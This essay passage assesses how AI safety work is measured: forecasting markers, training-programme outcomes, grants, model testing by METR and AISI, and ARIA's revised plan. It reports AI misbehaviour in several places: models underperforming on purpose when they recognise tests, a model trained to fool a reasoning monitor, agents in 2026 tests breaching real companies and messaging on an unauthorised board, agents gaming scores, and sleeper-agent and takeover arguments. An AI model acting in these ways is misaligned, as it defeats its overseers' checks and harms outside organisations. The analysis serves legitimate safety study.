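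The results of that test will be hard to interpret. Suppose the forecaster in the first example learns in 2030 that the event did not happen, but gives a forecast of 2 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. She may have ignored the answer, or she may have lowered her forecast because of it and then raised it again because of other news. A fairer test would compare forecasters who see the same news. Those who had said the answer would matter a lot should change their forecasts more than those who had said it would not.

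Earlier evidence suggests that stated updates are unstable. In the quick ratings, all the superforecasters who answered the question about deep learning revenue gave it no value, but in the longer survey it ranked second among the questions for 2030. In the other study, concerned participants considered how two AI disasters of increasing size would change their forecast of catastrophe. After ten minutes' thought, the median participant would have raised it to 37 per cent. In the version that allowed about an hour, the median was 17 per cent, which was lower than the group's starting forecast. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that such disasters would raise the forecast by showing that AI is dangerous but might also lower it by frightening governments into acting, and people who think for longer may give more weight to the government response.

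Forecasts of extinction also changed for reasons other than the markers. Between July 2023 and early 2024, one superforecaster went from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and another from 1 to 4.2 per cent, while all four of the questions they were then rating remained open. McCaslin and colleagues think that recent events or the exercise itself may have caused the change. Either way, if a marker is supposed to change a forecast by half, its effect will be hard to detect among fourfold changes from other causes.

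### What the rankings inherit

A ranking like this depends on forecasters' beliefs about how a catastrophe would happen, and if those beliefs are wrong, they will recommend watching the wrong events. The superforecasters and experts disagreed about whether a lack of aligned AI by 2070 is a nearly useless sign or the best one on the list, and they cannot both be right. Their track records don't show which group is right, because most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that close within two years. Also, only four to six experts answered each question, and the researchers had found them through their funders and contacts.

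One sensible response is to look for markers that groups with opposing beliefs would both accept. Three of the 13 questions on the shortlist scored in the top half for both groups: people shut out of their money and elections, an AI system shut down for seeking power, and heavy investment in AI with little sign of safety. If the groups are mistaken in different ways, a marker that both find informative is less likely to depend on either mistake. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they relied on the same sources.

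The arrows of a logic model also rest on opinions, usually without numbers, so this method's dependence on opinion is less of a disadvantage than it seems. When opinions are stated as numbers, the averaging rule will expose some contradictions. Many of the forecasters whom McCaslin and colleagues surveyed broke that rule at first, and the researchers asked them to correct their answers.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

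Forecasters usually improve by seeing their scores, but nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time for them to learn from it. Several partial substitutes for these scores exist.

The simplest approach is to score the early questions and give more weight to the people who did best. By 2030, the scores should show whether the sceptics or the concerned group had the more accurate view of AI in the 2020s. It is much less clear how far skill at predicting the next few years carries over to predicting the rest of the century.

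Researchers can also score forecasters against each other's predictions. In reciprocal scoring, each person predicts the median forecast of another capable group working separately, and scores higher the closer they get. If forecasters expect the other group to be careful and honest, their best strategy is to estimate the true answer as accurately as they can. A related method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

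These methods encourage effort and honesty, but they cannot detect an error that everyone shares, and reciprocal scoring discourages anyone from reporting an insight that the others lack. The answer that scores well also depends heavily on which group is the target. A participant in the adversarial collaboration would have scored well by answering 20 per cent if the target was the concerned group, and 0.12 per cent if it was the sceptics.

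A third approach is to turn the stated updates into questions that can be checked. Forecasters could predict what a panel's median forecast of extinction will be in 2030 if a given event has happened by then, and what it will be if it has not. One of the two predictions can then be scored. This still measures opinion about the catastrophe, but it would show whether people can foresee how evidence will change minds, which the method depends on. Researchers could learn faster by trying conditional trees on questions that resolve quickly, and the institute has already run an experiment on baseball games.

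### An informative event may not be worth causing

Even a perfect forecaster's ranking would not be a list of things to bring about or prevent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is dangerous and an 80 per cent chance that it is fairly harmless. Governments will pass a strict safety law in 80 per cent of the dangerous cases, because they will see alarming incidents, and in 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The law cuts the risk of catastrophe by a quarter in both cases, from 4 to 3 per cent if AI is dangerous and from 0.4 to 0.3 if it is not. Then

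forecast if the law passes = (0.16 × 3 + 0.08 × 0.3) / 0.24 = 2.1 per cent

forecast if it does not = (0.04 × 4 + 0.72 × 0.4) / 0.76 ≈ 0.6 per cent

Before anyone knows about the law, the forecast is 0.95 per cent. News that it has passed more than doubles the forecast, even though the law makes everyone safer. A funder who used the ranking to decide what to do would campaign against the law.

Rosenberg and colleagues discuss the same problem. They asked for forecasts "conditional on" each event, and most participants seem to have considered everything the event would imply about the world. The researchers therefore avoid concluding that particular events would be good or bad in themselves. A score of zero is just as ambiguous. Required testing may have scored zero because participants thought it useless, or because the bad news implied by its adoption cancelled out its benefits.

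Evaluators can deal with this by also asking how the forecast would change if a programme brought the event about and nothing else were different. In the example, the forecast would fall by 1 point if AI is dangerous and by 0.1 points if it is harmless, or by 0.28 points on average. A campaign that raised the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points in both cases would cut the risk by 0.1 × 0.28, or 0.028 points. Using the forecasts that follow from the news instead would suggest that the campaign raised the risk by about 0.15 points.

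The programme must also be able to influence the event. A war between major powers was among the concerned group's most informative events and would raise the group's median forecast to 40 per cent. However, a charity that tests AI systems can do almost nothing to prevent such a war. The charity should still watch for one, because it might change how urgent the work is, but should not judge its staff by whether it happens.

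A funder's decisions may not depend on the forecast. One participant in the adversarial collaboration argued that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance that AI kills 60 per cent of humanity as to a 25 per cent chance. For a funder who agrees, an event that raised the forecast from 1 to 3 per cent would be very informative but would not change where the money should go. A marker that helped the funder choose between two ways of spending the money would be more useful.

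## What AI safety work measures

AI safety organisations mostly count what their own work produces and what the people closest to it do next. They seldom choose markers by how much each would change a forecast. The table shows the usual chain for four kinds of work.

| Work | Usual chain | What organisations count | What they assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | Course → skilled people → jobs in AI safety → better safeguards → fewer catastrophes | Alumni, papers, jobs | The field lacks people more than anything else |
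| Technical research | Grant → new method → developers adopt it → safer systems → fewer catastrophes | Grants, papers, users of a tool | The method still works on more capable systems |
| Testing models | Test → evidence of danger → companies and governments act → fewer catastrophes | Models tested, flaws found | Someone acts on the evidence in time |
| Policy | Advice → new rule → companies comply → fewer catastrophes | Briefings, company policies, laws | Complying makes systems safer |

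### Training researchers

MATS is a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. It describes reducing risks from powerful AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained challenges", which is the assumption in the first row of the table. According to its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS had taken 446 fellows over four years, and they had co-authored more than 150 papers. About 80 per cent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and around 10 per cent had co-founded an AI safety start-up.

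MATS also has earlier indicators of progress. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that fellows rated their own technical skills 1.53 points higher on a ten-point scale by the end of the programme. Mentors thought that 77 per cent of the fellows they assessed could be the first author of a paper at a top conference and that 16 per cent could found a research organisation. The mentors' assessments are opinions about what fellows could do, and may be biased because the mentors had just spent months helping them.

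*Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 123 responses to a later alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, and gives a better idea of what fellows went on to do. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and so treats the results as evidence about the upper bound of the programme's impact. The results are not strictly an upper bound, though, because the analysis also counted blank answers as "no", which lowers some figures. The summary says alumni most often named connections and a stronger CV as benefits, followed by skills, but the survey's own count puts research and technical skill first, with 32 mentions against 30 for a stronger CV and 24 for connections.

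The survey also shows that delay can be mistaken for failure. Of the respondents from the two most recent groups, who had had less time to publish, 40 and 33 per cent had published something since the fellowship, compared with 64 to 100 per cent in earlier groups.

None of these figures has a comparison group, and MATS is not unusual in lacking one. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews what 17 training programmes had published about their results.

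| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with similar people who did not take part | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before the course ran | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25 per cent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such roles or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp, which has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that this is a selection effect, since well-funded programmes had little reason to commission one. He is probably right, but that means the donors with the most money at stake have asked for less public evidence than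 other donors.

A placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Suppose 80 of a course's 100 alumni work in AI safety, and 60 of them would have done so without the course. The course brought in the other 20. If equally good candidates would have filled half of those jobs, the course added the equivalent of 10 researchers, an eighth of the 80 alumni working in the field. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published anything on who else might have filled the jobs. In an earlier MATS survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and they may well have entered the field without the programme.

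Adding up different programmes' figures makes the problem worse, because two programmes can count the same person as a success. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay compiled the careers of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found that, by a preliminary count, around 80 per cent were still working in AI safety. Over 10 per cent had gone on to another fellowship.

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, a method called regression discontinuity. The programmes already score their applicants, and anyone can look up whether somebody works at a safety organisation eighteen months later. One programme is too small to do this alone. If 12 of the 15 people just above the cutoff were working in the field, and 9 of the 15 just below it, the gap could easily be due to chance. With the same proportions across 17 programmes,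 the counts would be 204 of 255 and 153 of 255, a gap that would almost never arise by chance.

Kidd objects that MATS exists mainly to speed people into the field, so evaluators should not test whether they would have entered it eventually. In an earlier survey, 10 per cent of alumni said the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said by one to six months. Kidd's point about the goal is fair, but evaluators can also measure speed by comparing how long each group of applicants took to find a first job. A stronger objection is that the comparison covers only applicants near the admission cutoff. If most of the benefit comes from the three or four best fellows, a study of borderline applicants will not measure it.

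Even a perfect estimate of how many people joined the field would not test the assumption that it is short of talent. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, which suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers, and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. If so, another junior researcher is worth less than the phrase "talent-constrained" implies. Some graduates may also make AI more capable instead of safer. The 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that three survey respondents were working on AI capabilities. That is a small number, but a negative theory of change should include this risk.

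### Research grants

Funders of technical research usually ask for a theory of change before they pay. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, received more than 800 applications for one round of alignment grants. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants sharpen their theories of change, and funded 60. This help should make it easier to see later which step in a theory went wrong. But it also fits every shortlisted applicant's theory to what the funder wants, so a good theory of change is no longer much evidence of a good project.

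Published reviews of what earlier grants achieved are scarce. Kidd reports that Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, has investigated MATS in detail several times but has not published the investigations. Manifund, which lets chosen experts give away its donors' money, looked back at its grants since 2023 in *Regranting in 2026*. It argues that because giving is "hits-based", a few successes can prove the programme's value. Its example is a $143,000 grant in August 2023 that helped start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

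A few large successes can justify many failures, but someone who looks only at successes can't tell how much the failures cost or whether another funder would have backed the same winner. The marker of success in this case is also another funder's decision, a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant shows that Coefficient Giving was impressed, perhaps with good reason, but it doesn't show that the research has made any AI system safer.

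MATS also lists Timaeus among its successes. Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, told MATS that Timaeus's research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that the programme probably brought it forward by more than a year. Manifund and MATS may both have been necessary for Timaeus to start when it did, and each can fairly claim a contribution, but a donor who adds the two claims together will count Timaeus twice.

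Whether developers use a method is more informative than whether it was published, because a method that no developer uses can't prevent anything directly. For example, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that governments, companies and academics around the world now use AISI's tools for testing models. This is evidence that they have adopted a way to measure risk. To show that research had reduced risk, an evaluator would need to find a safeguard that a developer installed because of the research, then check what the system does with the safeguard switched off.

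### Testing models

METR, an American charity that tests advanced AI systems, states one of the clearer theories of change. It publishes evidence about what AI systems can do, how dangerous they are and how well safeguards work, so that the world can "avoid catastrophic mistakes". The diagram in METR's *Progress Report* (2025) starts with three kinds of research and ends at a box labelled "Company risk management & government risk tracking".

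Between September and November 2025, METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its AI systems, assessed an OpenAI model before its release, and tested the abilities of four other models. These are outputs. The first outcome in the chain would be a company or government acting differently as a result.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists three routes to impact: informing officials, turning findings into international standards, and privately testing models for the companies that make them. AISI's counts also mostly measure its work rather than the effects of that work. Beaumont reports tests of more than 30 advanced models, dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 vulnerabilities found in one exercise with the company Grey Swan. A larger number of vulnerabilities could mean that the systems are worse or that the testers are better. It would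 be more useful to know how many the developers fixed, and whether testers then needed longer to find new ones.

AISI also borrows fault trees from nuclear and aviation engineers. For example, to study whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, its staff broke that ability into smaller ones and wrote 50 test tasks to cover them. The method identifies which abilities matter, but AISI lacks the long record of failures that reactor engineers use to estimate the probabilities in a fault tree.

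METR also developed the idea that AI developers should strengthen their safeguards as tests show their systems becoming more capable, and it reports that many developers have adopted policies based on this idea. But the number of adopters can stay the same even when their policies change. Semafor (2026) reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic still counts as an adopter because it still has a policy.

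The essay *Measuring is not enough anymore* uses the example of METR to examine whether measuring AI abilities is a good way to reduce existential risk compared with other strategies. The answer depends mostly on how the evidence affects decisions. Evaluators could study this much as they studied the nuclear grants, by picking one decision, finding out who had read the results, and asking those people what they would have done without them.

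### Rules and company policies

Policy work has the longest gap between what is measured and the outcome it is meant to produce. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to address two weaknesses it saw in the causal chain. The first is that regulators have the authority to test advanced models but lack the means to test for the right risks. The second is that the institutions that would use the results can be dismantled or left to duplicate one another's work. Founders Pledge in effect identified two support factors and funded them, which most organizations with a theory of change do not do.

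Laws are easy to count, but their effects can differ greatly, and some have no effect for years. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's rules for "high-risk" AI systems had been law for two years when, in July 2026, an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An evaluator who counted laws passed would have recorded two successes before companies had to comply with either.

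For each rule, an evaluator could instead ask what it requires that companies weren't already doing. If a law requires every developer to publish a safety policy and all the large ones already have, the law changes little at first. It may still matter later by stopping a company from withdrawing its policy under pressure from competitors. That would be a palliative gain of the kind the nuclear grantees claimed. An evaluator could look for it by comparing companies the law covers with companies it doesn't.

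### ARIA revises its theory

The clearest public case of an AI safety funder changing its theory comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a plan that ran roughly as follows:

mathematical tools and specialised AI → a demonstration of useful AI with proven safety limits → agreement that powerful AI should run only behind such limits → less risk

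The proofs would come from a "gatekeeper", a system that checks an AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model of what is safe. When ARIA (2024) opened its first call for funding, its chief executive, Ilan Gur, predicted that a successful demonstration would "materially change how we think about AI safety". The logic model's link from demonstration to agreement depended on that prediction.

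In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped choosing teams to build the specialised AI. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same thing. He now expected companies that were not trying to help the programme to produce many of the abilities it needed soon, "by default". He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team, and a colleague asked why they didn't stop at once.

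The failed assumption was about what would happen without ARIA's funding. The money would no longer have made much difference to whether specialised AI existed, though the AI might still have been as useful as the plan supposed. This smaller effect reduces the first factor in the product formula. Suppose ARIA had expected its funding to raise the chance of having the necessary AI by 2027 from 10 per cent to 90. If the chance without funding rises to 80 per cent and the chance with it stays at 90, the same grant adds 10 points instead of 80 and is worth an eighth as much.

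Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, reports a second change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so a later arrow had weakened too. The programme moved £18 million from the specialised AI to its mathematical tools and adopted a new chain:

open tools for proof → AI agents write software that they can prove correct → critical systems become harder to attack → society withstands AI-related shocks better

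Some evidence supports the middle of this chain. A decade ago, an American military research programme showed that engineers could make software meaningfully more secure by proving that it met its specification. Ammann acknowledges that people still have to write the specification, and that proving software meets the wrong one gives no protection.

ARIA used its theory of change as one should be used. It wrote down its assumptions, noticed within two years that two of them were failing, and moved the money. Many programmes with logframes never do this. The decision is also a rare example of METR's causal chain working, since Dalrymple cited METR's measurements as one of his reasons, although he had reached the same conclusion from using the models himself.

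The revision makes the programme harder to judge, though. Its final aim changed from gatekeepers to resilience when gatekeepers were no longer a viable goal, and a funder that can always change its aim can never be shown to have failed. The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann expects its most important applications to come from other people after that. ARIA could state before the programme ends what would count as evidence against the new theory. One possible test is whether the operators of a power grid or water system agree to run software built with the programme's tools.

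### Why tests of dangerous abilities give lower bounds

Programme staff can count alumni and laws, but measures of AI systems are more directly related to the danger. The most common is a test of whether a system can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why such tests can show that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one.

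Tests of an AI system establish only a minimum for what it can do, because when it fails a task, the testers may have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or stopped too soon. In Barnett and Thiergart's best example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of one kind of software flaw. Other researchers later gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Repeating the original test would have made the 5 per cent estimate more precise without revealing that the model could do better.

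Bayes' rule shows how much a test that finds nothing should lower the estimated chance that a system has a dangerous ability. Suppose testers put that chance at 50 per cent, and their test would reveal the ability 60 per cent of the time if the system had it. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.4 / 1.4, or 29 per cent. With a test that would reveal the ability 90 per cent of the time, it falls to 9 per cent. But nobody knows a test's actual detection rate, because testers can't count the abilities they have missed.

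How skilled testers must be at drawing out an AI system's abilities depends on the danger. If the concern is misuse by criminals, testers need only get better results from the system than the criminals could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, especially if testers have versions of the model without safety training and nobody steals the model. Outdoing a hostile government with its own experts is much harder. If the concern is that the system itself will act against its developers, testers must be better than the system at using its own abilities.

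A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, for instance by doing badly on purpose. A test that would normally reveal an ability 90 per cent of the time might then reveal it only 5 per cent of the time, and a clean result would lower the probability that the system has the ability only from 50 to 49 per cent. Beaumont reports that AISI has been trying out ways to detect deliberate failure.

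AISI also has experts question models by hand to find what its agenda calls the "ceiling" of their abilities. This is worth doing because experts find things that automatic tests miss. However, their results raise the lower bound on a model's abilities without establishing the ceiling, since a better expert may later get further with the same model.

Easy tests cause a similar problem at the top of the scale. METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. By late 2025, most of its tasks took a person eight hours or less, and the leading models could do many of them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A score at the top of such a scale is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

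Many safety policies also depend on weaker "precursor" abilities appearing early enough before dangerous ones to leave time to act. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap may be shorter than the time between tests, or that one advance may produce both abilities at once. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, if a dangerous task were twice as long as its precursor, a company that tested once a year could find neither ability in one test and both in the next. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) put it at 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's measure.

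Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 argument does not depend on what models could do at the time. It would weaken if researchers learned to read a system's abilities from its internal workings, because the limits they describe apply to tests of outward behaviour. Until then, a positive test result is a good reason to add safeguards, but a negative one does little to justify omitting them.

Some tests measure safeguards rather than abilities. METR's progress report describes experiments in which one AI system monitored another for signs that it was secretly working on a different task. When the hidden task was hard enough to need written reasoning, monitors that could read the reasoning were very effective, largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for evading them. But a small model that researchers trained directly against a monitor learned to fool it, an example of Goodhart's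 law. A monitor's success rate is therefore a useful marker only while nobody is training the system, even by accident, to beat that monitor.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Other tests aim to measure good behaviour, such as truthfulness or a grasp of ethics. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. On many of the tests, the more capable models scored better. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

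Suppose a truthfulness test consists mostly of factual questions. A larger model answers more of them correctly because it has learned more facts, and its score rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If every model of that size scores about 80, the developer's safety team has added nothing to the score. If similar models score 70, the team may deserve credit for the other 10 points. As before, the comparison estimates the counterfactual, here with models of equal ability as the control group.

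A score that rises with a model's general ability is a poor indicator of a safety programme's effect, because it would have risen without the programme. A more capable model may still be more truthful, which benefits its users whatever the cause. The score may also rise while the danger grows, if the same gain in ability makes the model better at breaking into computers.

### Agents that reached real systems

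In the summer of 2026, AI systems acted outside a test in ways that many tests were meant to predict. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

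METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

The break-in caused harm, so for Hugging Face it was an accident. It may also have been a near miss for something much worse. The barriers between the agents failed, as did the barrier between the test and the outside world, and OpenAI did not discover the source of the attack until a week after it ended. The agents' narrow aim seems to be part of what limited the damage, and nobody had designed it as a safeguard.

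Nuclear regulators can estimate the probability that a near miss would have led to an accident because they know the reactor's remaining safeguards and roughly how often each one fails. Nobody has an agreed list of the barriers between a break-in like this and a catastrophe, or knows how often those barriers fail. One analyst could put the probability of catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in a million, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

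The event can still be useful without a score. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Within months, tests run by two companies had failed to keep AI systems away from real targets. This seems closer to a shared problem, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, than to bad luck at one site, so it would be useful to find out whether other developers have checked their own test environments.

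The number of further disclosures will be hard to interpret, since it may reflect more breaches or more honesty. An evaluator could get less ambiguous evidence by recording how long each breach lasted before the developer noticed, and whether the developer or the victim found it first. If developers began to catch breaches by their own agents within minutes, that would be good evidence that at least one barrier had improved.

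### A test result that stopped a release

Most of the chains in this section depend on somebody changing a decision because of a marker. OpenAI apparently did this in late September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account, so the details are less certain than those of the Hugging Face case.

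This is better evidence of influence than most of what the training and testing programmes can offer. OpenAI changed its plan after a test gave a bad result, and would probably have released the model otherwise. But the test may have been only part of what Mayne calls a package of causes, because the July break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to take this kind of failure seriously. A year earlier, the same result might have been reported without changing the plan.

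The decision also changes what the test can measure in future. Once a bad score has stopped a release, the company's engineers have a strong reason to train the next version until the score improves. They may fix the underlying fault or teach the model to behave well only in the situations the test covers. Outside testers could help distinguish the two by trying the next version on tasks OpenAI's engineers have never seen.

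## Do good markers show that the risk of an AI catastrophe has fallen?

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model suggests that a marker can change what a company does. A funder also wants to know whether the work behind such markers has made a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a charity pays for a new way of training AI models, and the share of test questions on which the models lie falls from 40 to 10 per cent. To conclude that the work lowered the risk of catastrophe, the funder needs five premises:

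1. The work moved the marker.
2. The marker lies on a path to catastrophe.
3. Whatever links the marker to catastrophe in today's systems will still hold in the systems that could cause one.
4. The work does not raise the risk by another route.
5. The marker stays truthful when people or AI systems have reasons to distort it.

If all five are true, the risk has fallen, though we can't tell from them by how much. If any is false, the risk may still have fallen, but the marker no longer shows it.

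### Cause, relevance and honesty

To credit the training method with the fall in lying, the funder needs to estimate how often the model would lie without it. If similar models trained without the method now lie 12 per cent of the time, because every developer has been working on the problem, the method accounts for only two points of the 30-point fall.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that benchmark scores do not measure existential risk directly. To show that a marker is relevant, an assessor has to connect the ability a test measures to a way of using the system, a way it could fail or be misused, and the harm that would follow. For example, a lower rate of lying is relevant if the feared catastrophe involves a system that hides its plans from the people supervising it, but it offers little protection against an honest system that helps a terrorist make a virus.

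AI systems, as well as people, now game markers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to make other models behave better, and caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internal activity of 15 models and found that their ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use increased predictably with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) did not find that pattern within the three model families it covered, so the effect of size is unsettled. Test recognition has already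 hindered evaluation in practice. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned that it was in a test.

### The case that lessons carry over

Nobody can safely test a training method on a system capable of killing everyone. The funder must therefore assume that what works on today's models will also work on such a system, or at least that researchers will learn enough from today's models to fix whatever stops working.

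Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, defends this assumption in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He argues that AI abilities have grown quickly but continuously, so there are many steps between a failure that leaks private data and one that kills everyone. On this view, developers will see failures of growing size and can record which safety methods keep working as models improve. People might explain those failures away and still end in disaster, but only after missing many chances to prevent it.

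Some researchers create the failures they want to study. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to become "sleeper agents", whose deceptive behaviour survived later safety training. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) extends this approach to groups of AI agents and compares its advantage to that of using laboratory animals. Biologists can control the causes of what happens to these animals, even if the animals don't represent those in the wild. Such an experiment can show that a failure is possible and that a particular remedy doesn't fix it, but not how often the failure would arise if researchers hadn't created it.

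### The case that the decisive failure is different

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of this approach, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". In online notes to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares develop the point by dividing the future into the time before AI systems could kill everyone if they chose to and the time after. Researchers can test their methods and learn from failures only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

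In their example, someone who is considering making a colleague called Bob dictator of a country first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up and remove him, so his behaviour is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Barak replies that there would be many Bobs, each with a little more power than the last. He finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks.

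The disagreement is mostly about whether a dangerous motive would be visible early. Another participant in the discussion described how it might not be. Suppose AI systems above ability level 3 can reliably hide their aims, and systems at level 10 can take over. Researchers can then study hidden aims only in systems below level 3, but their methods have to work at level 10. Systems that are bad at hiding their aims may also differ in important ways from those that are good at it. Barak expects the tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one generation to the next, so that somebody would notice it in time.

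Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence about a system that could gain from betrayal. Their argument applies less to misuse by people. If criminals will be able to use prompts to get past a future model's safeguards, they can probably get past a present model's safeguards in a similar way, and developers can learn from their attempts.

Even if progress is gradual, a method that has worked so far may not work for much longer. Suppose a method has carried over to each of four new generations of models. Someone who began with no view about how often it would carry over should give it a 5/6 chance of working on the next generation, but only a 1/3 chance of working on all of the next ten. Both figures assume that each new generation is a repeat of the same trial, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption.

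### What experiments have found

Experiments in 2026 tested whether improvements carry over across small gaps in ability, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues had agents develop training methods on small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including lying and flattery. The improvements from the best methods held for all ten in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Methods tuned on a single test did not generalise, so a funder should be suspicious of a project that reports only one score.

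They also tried using a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The version that Anthropic released after its full safety training scored 72 per cent.

This is good evidence that some safety methods survive a modest increase in ability. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general ability, and the early version had already received some safety training. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. That would be the obvious next test, because developers use such training to make models more capable.

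*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for models that handle images as well as text. It tested whether they could foresee harmful consequences when nobody had stated a harmful intention. Standard safety training helped less as models grew, and it made the results worse for one advanced model, Qwen3-VL, where much of what it changed was punctuation. A written set of safety principles helped the same model considerably, so larger models could still be improved.

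These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that some methods carry over to new generations of models better than others, and that researchers should check this for each generation. A funder could ask researchers to predict how well their method will work on the next generation before they try it. A record of accurate predictions would be better evidence than a record of successes, because it would show that the researchers understood when the method fails.

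Until then, evaluators can discount results from tests that differ greatly from real use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends safety factors like those engineers use for bridges, with larger factors where a simulation is less reliable as a guide to real use. For example, an evaluator might divide a claimed benefit by two if the tests closely resembled real use, and by 20 if researchers had tested a single agent but companies would run hundreds together. Nobody knows what number to use for a system able to take over.

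### How safety work could raise the risk

The surrogate paradox matters in practice for AI safety because the same work often makes AI both safer and more useful. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems by making AI easier to sell. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s to make AI do what people want. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start an expensive race between companies.

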